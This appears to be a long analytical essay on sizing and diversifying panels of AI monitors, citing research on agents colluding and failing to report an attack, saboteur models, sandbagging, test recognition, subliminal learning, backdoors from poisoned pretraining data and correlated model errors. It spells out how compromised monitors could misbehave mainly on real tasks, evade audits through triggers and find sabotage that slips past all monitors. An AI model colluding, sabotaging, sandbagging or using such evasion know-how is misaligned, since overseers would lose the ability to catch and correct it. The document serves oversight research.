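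The agents built a message board that their developer had not intended them to have. The incident weakens Drexler's hope of limiting communication, but it doesn't show that the agents could have coordinated without communicating. Anderson adds that OpenAI cleared the original board without noticing it, and the agents eventually set it up again.

The agents' failure to report one another is the most worrying result for a rule that relies on a single flag. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert people, and none of those agents did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data, but neither reported the attack. Some of the agents saw no way to reach a human, or thought that reporting wasn't part of their task. Monitors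 would have an easier choice, since reporting is their job and they have a way to do it.

Greater capability alone doesn't guarantee cooperation. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told eight language models to maximise their group's revenue in a game where helping cost nothing. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. These are old models, and the July agents cooperated far better without being asked, so the result gives no reason to think current models can't collude. But it suggests that cooperation depends on training and circumstances as well as intelligence.

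### What remains open about monitors from different developers

All or nearly all of the July agents came from OpenAI. About 95% were an unreleased research model and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. The 700 attackers are therefore closer to two independent cases of a model joining than to 700. They are a reasonable warning about a panel of monitors built from one company's models, but much weaker evidence about a panel that mixes models from several companies.

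The 90% figure shouldn't serve as an estimate of r even for a single developer. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never found the board, and Anderson points out that those that did were probably already looking for ways to cheat. A sound monitor with an ordinary task might be harder to recruit. The agents also believed that a model would read their transcripts to check for cheating. The schemes that Wijk and colleagues describe were meant to fool that model or tamper with the scoring rather than recruit the model.

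The investigation itself was closer to a test of monitors, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts for Wijk and colleagues, had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. In *How good are slop-vestigators?*, researchers had models from several developers investigate a later swarm of OpenAI agents. OpenAI's models were less likely than the others to suggest that the swarm came from inside an AI company, even when the researchers altered the data to point to Anthropic, so simple loyalty to OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Models from one developer seem to share a leaning here that other models have less of, which is a reason to include several developers' models on a panel, though the test measured judgement and not collusion.

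Other developers' models cooperate without permission too. According to Anderson, UK AISI found that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that were meant to be separate. But when Anthropic put Claude agents with conflicting goals into a shared codebase, the agents tried to shut one another down, even using self-replicating malware. As Drexler would predict, being the same model didn't make them allies. Opposing goals don't reliably prevent collusion, though, because Claude agents competing in a simulated business formed illegal cartels.

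None of these cases shows monitors from different developers colluding against an operator. But the If Anyone Builds It page notes that separately trained AIs can already send each other secret messages, so they may be able to collude. Anderson advises that the monitor be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from another family.

When choosing a panel size, the cautious assumption is that if one model from a developer would join a plot, all of that developer's models would. Suppose the pool of twenty has five monitors from each of four developers. If one developer's models all collude, K is 5 and 11 seats are enough to prevent capture. If two developers' models collude with each other, K is 10 and no panel is secure.

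## How many of the pool are compromised, and how that could be known

Every panel size so far depends on a figure for K or f, and the operator has to get it from somewhere.

An operator that is unsure of the compromised share needs a larger panel than its average estimate would require. Suppose it thinks the share in a large pool is equally likely to be 10%, 20% or 30%. At the average of 20%, a panel of 83 is ample for a million tasks. But if the true share is 30%, compromised members would capture a panel of that size about 68 times in a million draws. The operator therefore has a one-in-three chance of failing, and it would need about 180 seats to avoid that.

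### Why Algorand can assume 80%

Algorand's committee sizes depend on an 80% honest share, which its designers assumed and did not measure. Algorand's *Security Model* states this assumption and notes that a lower share would require larger committees.

The case for the assumption is economic. Gilad and colleagues weight the lottery by money, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting one account into a thousand pseudonyms and has to acquire a fifth of the money to get a fifth of the votes. Some other networks also take a security deposit and punish users who break the rules.

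Copies of a model in a pool of monitors are like pseudonyms used by one person. Starting twenty instances of one model costs almost nothing, and an operator that counts them as twenty members gives that model twenty votes. Training runs are probably the closest equivalent to money as a basis for assigning weight, because a new base model is expensive to train from scratch. The operator could give each base model the same weight in the lottery, however many instances of it are running.

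That would stop copying from inflating a model's influence, but it wouldn't make compromise expensive. The developer, who doesn't want a compromised model, pays for the training run. An outsider can slip something into the training data for very little money, and a model can pick up bad aims by accident at no extra cost. In Algorand, an attacker has to pay twice as much for twice as many votes, whereas a single fault in training can affect many monitors at once. The operator therefore has no economic reason to expect a low f and has to rely on testing.

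### What a clean audit rules out

Suppose the operator of a pool of twenty audits five members chosen at random, using a perfect test, and finds none compromised. If nine of the twenty were compromised, the chance of this result would be C(11, 5)/C(20, 5) = 462/15,504, or 3.0%. If eight were, it would be 5.1%. At 95% confidence, the audit therefore rules out nine or more but not eight, and with eight compromised, a panel needs 17 seats to be certain of avoiding capture. At 99% confidence, which better fits a failure allowance of 1%, the audit can't rule out even ten, and no panel size is safe if ten are compromised.

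Real tests miss some compromised members, so the operator can't simply seat the five that passed, as a perfect test would allow. If a test catches only half of the compromised members it examines, a pool with ten of them passes the same audit 22% of the time. The table shows the largest number of compromised members, K, that a clean audit leaves possible at 95% confidence, and how many seats the panel then needs to make capture impossible.

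| Members audited, none flagged | Perfect test | Test that catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 (17 seats) | 17 (no size works) |
| 10 | 3 (7 seats) | 9 (19 seats) |
| 15 | 2 (5 seats) | 6 (13 seats) |
| 20 | 0 (1 seat) | 4 (9 seats) |

The last column assumes that the test has an independent chance of catching each compromised member. If the test never detects some kinds of compromise, twenty members that share one of those faults will all pass, and auditing all twenty will reveal no more than auditing one.

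A mediocre test still helps when its misses are independent. If 20% of a large pool is compromised, and the operator removes every member the test flags, a test that catches half of the compromised members lowers the compromised fraction f to about 11%. For a million tasks, the general formula then gives a panel of 41 seats instead of 83.

### How well current tests work

Auditors can already catch models that make no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then read the most suspicious ones and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

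The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually recognised the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of them obscured the evidence. An operator that audited its monitors automatically and looked only at the totals would have cleared the other two.

Compromised models are harder to detect when they conceal their behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts, and the best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. A test that catches half therefore fairly describes current performance on these models. The rate varied a lot with how the models had learned the behaviour. The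 best tool worked more than 80% of the time on models that had learned it from written descriptions, but helped much less with those that had learned it from examples.

The results are worse when a model misbehaves only in rare circumstances. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage harmful acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met the condition. Five methods of questioning them detected nothing until the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and even then no method succeeded more than 17% of the time. A monitor that is loyal to one party and passes bad work only when that party benefits would be a similar case.

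Tests also raise false alarms, which matter to an operator with only twenty monitors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team caught one underperformer, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. When it could also retrain the models, it classified two correctly, which is still fewer than guessing would get on average.

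Retraining on a single correct demonstration of the task did restore full performance in every underperforming model. It sometimes also improved models that had not been holding back, so it was a poor detector. But an operator may not need to know which monitors were holding back. It could train all of them on a few correct verdicts and so reduce K without measuring it. The researchers caution that their models underperformed because of a trained-in password, and that a model with its own reasons to underperform might resist the retraining.

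Access to a model's weights also helps. In a test described in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model. It flagged 40 of 47 updates that contained a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) and 7 of 320 clean ones. When its instructions described the hidden behaviour as intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models tested, after excluding six others that didn't show their hidden behaviour clearly enough. An operator that rents monitors from other companies usually won't have the weights, so it can't use either method itself.

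### Monitors that recognise a test

One of the saboteurs in the Anthropic audit considered whether a request was a test. It reasoned that if it was, refusing the harmful action would "build trust" and give it more freedom to sabotage later. It refused, so its behavior in that conversation matched that of a harmless model.

Models are getting better at telling tests from real work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Each model's score is how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each closed-source developer did best.

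A rough calculation shows how much such a score could help a compromised monitor. Suppose its suspicion that it is being tested follows one bell curve for tests and another of equal width for real work. With a score of 0.89, it could misbehave on about 54% of real tasks while misbehaving on only 5% of tests. With a score of 0.76, it could misbehave on about 26% of real tasks at the same 5% rate on tests. These transcripts came from public benchmarks, though, and an operator can make its tests harder to recognise by altering a single action in a genuine transcript.

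Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. But according to the news site Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested far more often than its predecessor did, and Apollo Research, which had early access, concluded that this made its results less useful. Anthropic acknowledges in its report on Claude Mythos 5 that the model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions underestimates how often it recognises one.

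### Members compromised together

Even an accurate estimate of the average compromised share can mislead, because members may be compromised in groups. Suppose each of the twenty monitors has a 20% chance of being compromised. The number compromised, K, averages 4 whether monitors are compromised independently or in groups, but the chance that K is disastrously high depends greatly on the grouping.

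| Make-up of the pool | Chance that half or more are compromised |
|---|---|
| 20 unrelated models | 0.3% |
| 4 unrelated models, 5 copies of each | 18% |
| 20 copies of one model | 20% |

Models that share only an ancestor can also acquire one another's faults. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how the experiment works:

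1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on what is left.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it now often names the cat.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to have the same starting weights. Let Δ be the teacher's weights minus those starting weights. When Δ is small, the teacher's answer to a prompt differs from the student's by JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the answer changes with each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference between their answers moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The movement along Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative. So whatever the prompt is about, the step can't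 move the student away from the teacher along Δ, and it usually moves the student closer. The argument doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

The traits can be more serious than a fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on prompts with men's. Another student, also trained on number sequences, tried to hack a chess game in 58.3% of attempts, up from 10.9% before training.

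Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and usually vanished when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got transfer when training all the weights of a small model. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

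Larger models show a similar contrast. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that after training on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model, another copy of that model named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama model did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models. Traits seem to pass between families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of poisoning text that worked regardless of which model wrote it and which model trained on it, even after another model had paraphrased every sample.

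The danger is greatest when an operator makes cheap monitors by fine-tuning copies of one base model on the verdicts of another model from the same base. Checking the verdicts for signs of bad intent would not make them safe to train on. When estimating K, the operator should treat all monitors with the same base and the same teacher as one unit, either all sound or all compromised.

### A few hundred documents

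Shared training data could compromise models that have no common ancestor, because developers train their models on public web text and anyone can add to it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents to poison a large model as a small one. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents had no effect, but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poison made up 0.00016%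 of the training data.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text so that an agent would run an attacker's command when it met file paths containing a certain company's name. They then put the agents through normal further training on clean data. In 32 attempts per prompt, the largest model ran the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. In tests on ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models never ran the command. Some of the effect remained when the poison was one part in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

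A backdoor of this kind suits an attack on a panel because all the monitors read the same transcript. If the transcript contains the trigger, every poisoned member changes its vote on that task without needing to coordinate. The poisoned members vote honestly on all other tasks, so an audit that doesn't include the trigger finds K = 0.

Neither team tested whether one set of documents could compromise several developers' models at once. It seems possible, since developers collect much of the same web text and the number of documents needed hardly depends on model size, but developers also filter that text differently. Inspecting the training data may detect poisoning better than questioning the finished model. When Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate samples of their training data, it picked out poisoned examples that questioning the trained models had not revealed. However, those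 examples made up at least 3% of the data, about 30 times the share in Hu and colleagues' main experiment and thousands of times the smallest shares that had an effect.

### A floor under the risk

Suppose the operator thinks there is a 1% chance that some shared cause, such as a common teacher or poisoned data, has compromised 60% of a large pool. Otherwise, the compromised fraction f is 20%. The table gives the chance that compromised members capture at least one panel over a million tasks under majority voting.

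| Seats | If f is 20% | With the 1% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| 71 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 83 | 0.05% | 1.05% |
| 201 | almost 0 | 1.00% |

The risk never falls below 1% at any panel size, because every draw comes from the same pool. An operator who allows a 1% risk of failure therefore has no margin left. Bad luck in one draw doesn't carry over to the next, but a shared cause affects all million draws. When 60% of the pool is compromised, adding seats increases the risk, and compromised members capture about 75% of panels of 11 but 97% of panels of 83.

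The floor applies to majority voting. If 40% of the pool is still sound and any single flag stops the work, a panel of 37 leaves less than a 1% chance that compromised members ever fill every seat, even in the bad case. But the any-flag rule brings back all its false alarms, and it doesn't help if the shared cause has reached every member.

The 1% figure is invented, and no one has a good way to measure the real one. Developers' own estimates are judgements and can change quickly. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Such a revision affects every monitor built from those models, so it changes the floor as well as the estimate for any one member.

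### What voting records and planted tasks can add

An operator could try to lower its estimate of how many monitors are compromised over time by planting tasks with known problems among the real ones and recording which monitors miss them. This takes many tasks because sound monitors make mistakes too. If a sound monitor misses 20% of the planted problems and a compromised one misses 25%, the operator needs about 750 planted tasks to tell them apart reliably.

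Shared mistakes can make sound monitors look as if they are colluding. If two sound monitors each miss 20% of problems and their errors are independent, both will miss the problem on about 40 of 1,000 planted tasks. With the error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, that number rises to about 102. An operator that expected independent errors would therefore suspect almost every pair in the pool. Compromised monitors can also avoid detection by passing only the kinds of bad work that sound monitors often miss. And if the operator doesn't know the right answers and scores monitors against the panel's verdict instead, a monitor that catches a problem the others miss gets the worst score.

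If testers plant a problem so obvious that no sound monitor would miss it, any miss is suspicious. But obvious problems are also the easiest to recognise as tests. Subtle problems look more like real work, though sound monitors can miss them too, so a miss is only weak evidence that a monitor is compromised.

A clean record on obvious problems is still some evidence that monitors are sound. Suppose half of the operator's 1% estimate comes from causes that would make monitors fail one planted task in a hundred, and half from causes that stay hidden until a trigger or a large enough prize appears. After 500 planted tasks without a failure, the operator can almost rule out the first kind, and its estimate falls to about 0.5%. Another million clean results would not lower it noticeably, because monitors with the hidden kind of problem pass those tests as reliably as sound ones do.

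## Whether mixing developers and kinds of model separates their failures

Operators are often advised to use monitors from different developers. One reason is that a fault in one company's training run is less likely to affect another company's models. Another is that models from different developers should make different honest mistakes, so one catches what another misses. Software engineers made the same assumption in the late 1970s with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output.

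### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The case for N-version programming rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million more and counted a failure whenever any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

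Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures in the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. Programs from one university shared failures with programs from the other. Some of the shared failures came from gaps in the students' geometry, such as forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

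The result set off a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to propose the method, and several of his former students blamed the experiment's loose development process, small problem and short acceptance test. In their own experiment with six programs, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these were identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a vote compares outputs, not faults, and that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Their critics had never tested for independence. A NASA team that included one of the critics did test for it, on 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected it.

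Voting still helped a great deal. The reply gives an average failure rate of about 40 in a million for three of the students' programs voting together, against 700 for one program alone. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 1 in a million, calculated from the individual failure rates. A majority of all 27 would have been right on every test, because no more than eight ever failed on the same one. The evidence supports Knight and Leveson's claim, which was only that predictions based on independence are too optimistic.

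In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. If two monitors each miss one bad task in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same task about once in 100 million. An operator would have to test about 300 million bad tasks without a joint miss to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher.

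### The same problem, written by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

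Changing the tool made little difference, although most of the tools ran only one developer's models. Among pairs of programs in which both failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different tools. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake. They were asked to find the smallest circle containing three points but computed the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger.

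Voting in groups of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so voting did much less to correct the mistake that many of them shared.

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' when run singly, with 387 failures on average against 700, but more often in groups of three, with 131 against about 40. These results come from one specification, and a different one could reverse the order. They fit Kohli's finding that people's errors overlap less than models' do.

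A vote of all 48 programs would again have been right every time, because 27 of them never failed. In both experiments only a minority made the shared mistakes, so a large enough panel would outvote them. A large panel gives much less protection when its monitors miss a fifth of bad work than when its programs fail once in a few thousand tests, because more than half of the monitors can easily make the same mistake.

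### The same wrong answers from 349 models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's with 349 models and Stanford's HELM with 71. On HELM, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models chose randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

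Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate what makes two models' errors more alike. The last row of the table is the sum of their estimates for a pair of models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not known |
| Both more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

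An operator who picks strong models from different developers therefore loses some or all of the benefit of mixing developers. On HELM, which has most of the well-known commercial models, the loss is far larger than the benefit. Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

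They also simulated a job market in which firms rank applicants with language models. Firms hired the best applicants most reliably when each used a recent, accurate model from a different company, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random. Results were worst when every firm used the same model. The trade-off between accuracy and differences in errors could be different for a panel that votes, because each firm in the hiring market makes its own decision.

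### Judges that favour models like themselves

Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

**κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).**

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Suppose two monitors each give the right pass-or-flag verdict 90% of the time. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of tasks. If they actually agree on 91%, then κ = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between the level expected from independent monitors and complete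 agreement. For two equally accurate monitors that give pass-or-flag verdicts without probabilities, κ equals the error correlation that Kohli measured.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, since the more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the judges. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

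A panel's monitors should therefore differ from the agent they watch as well as from one another. Five varied monitors are a poor check if all five would make the mistakes the agent is most likely to make.

That kind of difference seems to be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more capable groups. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but Li and colleagues' results for newer judges, described above, don't suggest that the trend has reversed.

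### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Models might fail together only because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing. They estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then looked for correlation that these didn't explain. On HELM, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

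Jo and colleagues show that the method can miss correlation between similar models, because it estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When they fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, even those closely related models looked independent, because the method classed whatever they all missed as hard. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. HELM's models may therefore be nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be too alike for the method to detect their correlation. On the more varied Hugging Face leaderboard, some correlation remained and seemed to follow the models' origins.

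An operator loses the same amount from a joint miss under either explanation, but the remedy differs. Another developer's model will also miss tasks that are hard for every language model, but if the models share a blind spot because they share training data and methods, a model trained very differently could help. The Hugging Face result is some evidence that shared training is the cause, at least among open models.

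### Two monitors that accept the same false claim

Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't carry over directly to pass-or-flag verdicts, because two monitors that both give the wrong verdict always agree. The relevant measure is how often both are wrong, which *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives from each monitor's error rate and the correlation between their errors. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each monitor accepts a false claim, and let FA (false agreement) be the chance that both do. A monitor scores 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one.

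1. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both monitors accept, so its average is FA.
2. The covariance of the scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which is FA − p₁p₂.
3. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)).
4. Rearranging gives **FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).**

If accepting a false claim stands for passing bad work, the chance that two monitors both accept the same false claim is the miss rate of a two-seat panel on which either member's flag stops the work. If two monitors each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors adds 0.36 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 5.8 percentage points, for a total of 9.8%.

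| Error rates | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 17% and 17% | 0.36 | 8.0% |
| 20% and 26% | 0.26 | 9.8% |
| 1% and 1% | 0.36 | 0.37% |
| 1% and 1% | 0.26 | 0.27% |
| 1% and 1% | 0 | 0.01% |

Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 helps about as much as lowering both error rates from 20% to 17%. But this benefit disappears if the less correlated partner accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%.

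Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities on five datasets of true and false claims, using 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They mostly used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The mass-mean probe compares a claim's activations with the averages for true and for false claims. The other kind uses logistic regression to fit a boundary between the activations for true and false claims.

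| Pairs of models | Correlation, mass-mean | Both accept, mass-mean | Correlation, logistic | Both accept, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowered the correlation with both probes, but joint acceptance fell by less than a percentage point with the mass-mean probe and rose slightly with the logistic probe. The rise is probably due to two models that were less accurate than average and appear only in mixed pairs, because each is the only model in its family. Without them, joint acceptance with the logistic probe is 8.4% for both kinds of pair. The improvement with the mass-mean probe remains, but it is no longer statistically significant among models of similar size. Joint acceptance for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator learns much more by testing the pair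 it plans to use than by checking who made the models.

Accuracy also explains why the probes did better than the models' own yes-or-no answers. After Gorbett and colleagues matched how often each method accepted claims, 13.3% of false claims were accepted by both of two models' answers, and 9.1% by both of two mass-mean probes. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared answers with answers and probes with probes, so their results don't show how well a probe on one model would complement another model's yes-or-no answer.

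Correlation accounts for about half of joint acceptance here because these models make so many errors. For monitors that each miss only 1% of bad work, it accounts for nearly all of it, as the last rows of the worked example show. Joint misses by such monitors would be 37 times rarer with full independence than with a correlation of 0.36. Changing families lowers the correlation only slightly, so it removes about a quarter of the joint misses. Halving both monitors' error rates would remove about half. The more accurate monitor is therefore usually the better choice, unless the less accurate one makes errors that barely overlap with the others'.

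### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors that voting records don't. Gorbett and colleagues ask each monitor about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A monitor that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two monitors each accept both, they must have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on FA.

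Suppose two monitors judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim. The operator can see those 6 contradictions, so it knows that FA is at least 6%. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look the same as correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels or further assumptions, no method can give a higher lower bound.

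The bound catches more errors in some monitors than in others. With the models' tendency to say yes removed, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their answers, depending on the dataset. For the probes, the range was 5% to 77%. The method works worst on monitors that have learned to be consistent, which are the ones an operator would prefer to use. An operator could expose some careless members by asking each monitor separately whether a transcript is safe and whether it is unsafe, but a compromised monitor could easily give consistent answers.

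### A different kind of judge

Different developers' models may fail alike because they are all the same kind of system. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two *decision models*, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, so they don't reason in words before they decide. The comparison covered 5,003 judgements that people had also made, including marks for essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies.

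The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on the 84 graded judgements where Jev was most confidently wrong, 12 from each of seven datasets. If their errors were independent, the figure would have been about 50.3%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%, compared with 47.9% if errors were independent. Larger models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often, at 94.8%.

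Combining the two kinds of judge therefore gained little. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that keeps a decision model's confident verdicts and sends the doubtful cases to one of the fast language models. Even with the threshold chosen in hindsight, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. A jury's median verdict never did significantly better than the most accurate judge.

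Two details weaken the result. Human raters had disagreed with one another on most of Jev's confident errors, so some of these may be defensible answers. The Decider's origins also aren't fully separate, because Perplexity built it from a Qwen language model and trained it partly on labels from a close relative of GPT-5.6 Luna. Jev's training data are secret. The experiment shows that a new output format doesn't separate failures, but it can't show what a judge with fully separate origins would do.

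### When the agent is looking for the gap

None of these studies tested monitors against deliberate deception. They used exam questions, essays and geometry problems that were not chosen to fool a particular judge.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much diversity would slow an agent that searches for sabotage all the monitors miss. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of the kinds of sabotage available to the agent, which tries one kind after another and learns each time whether it got through. With a correlation of 0.36, the agent would need about 270 tries on average to get past both monitors. At 0.26 it would need about 370, and with independent monitors 10,000. Mixing families would delay the agent somewhat, but not by much if it can test its work in private.

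The case for mixing developers is stronger for limiting compromise than for reducing shared honest errors. In the number-sequence experiments described earlier, traits passed much more readily between copies of one model than between model families. A fault in a developer's training is also likely to affect all its models. A mixed pool can therefore keep K low even if it barely changes how often sound members err together. Correlations between honest errors on exam questions don't measure that benefit.

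### People, tests and formal checks

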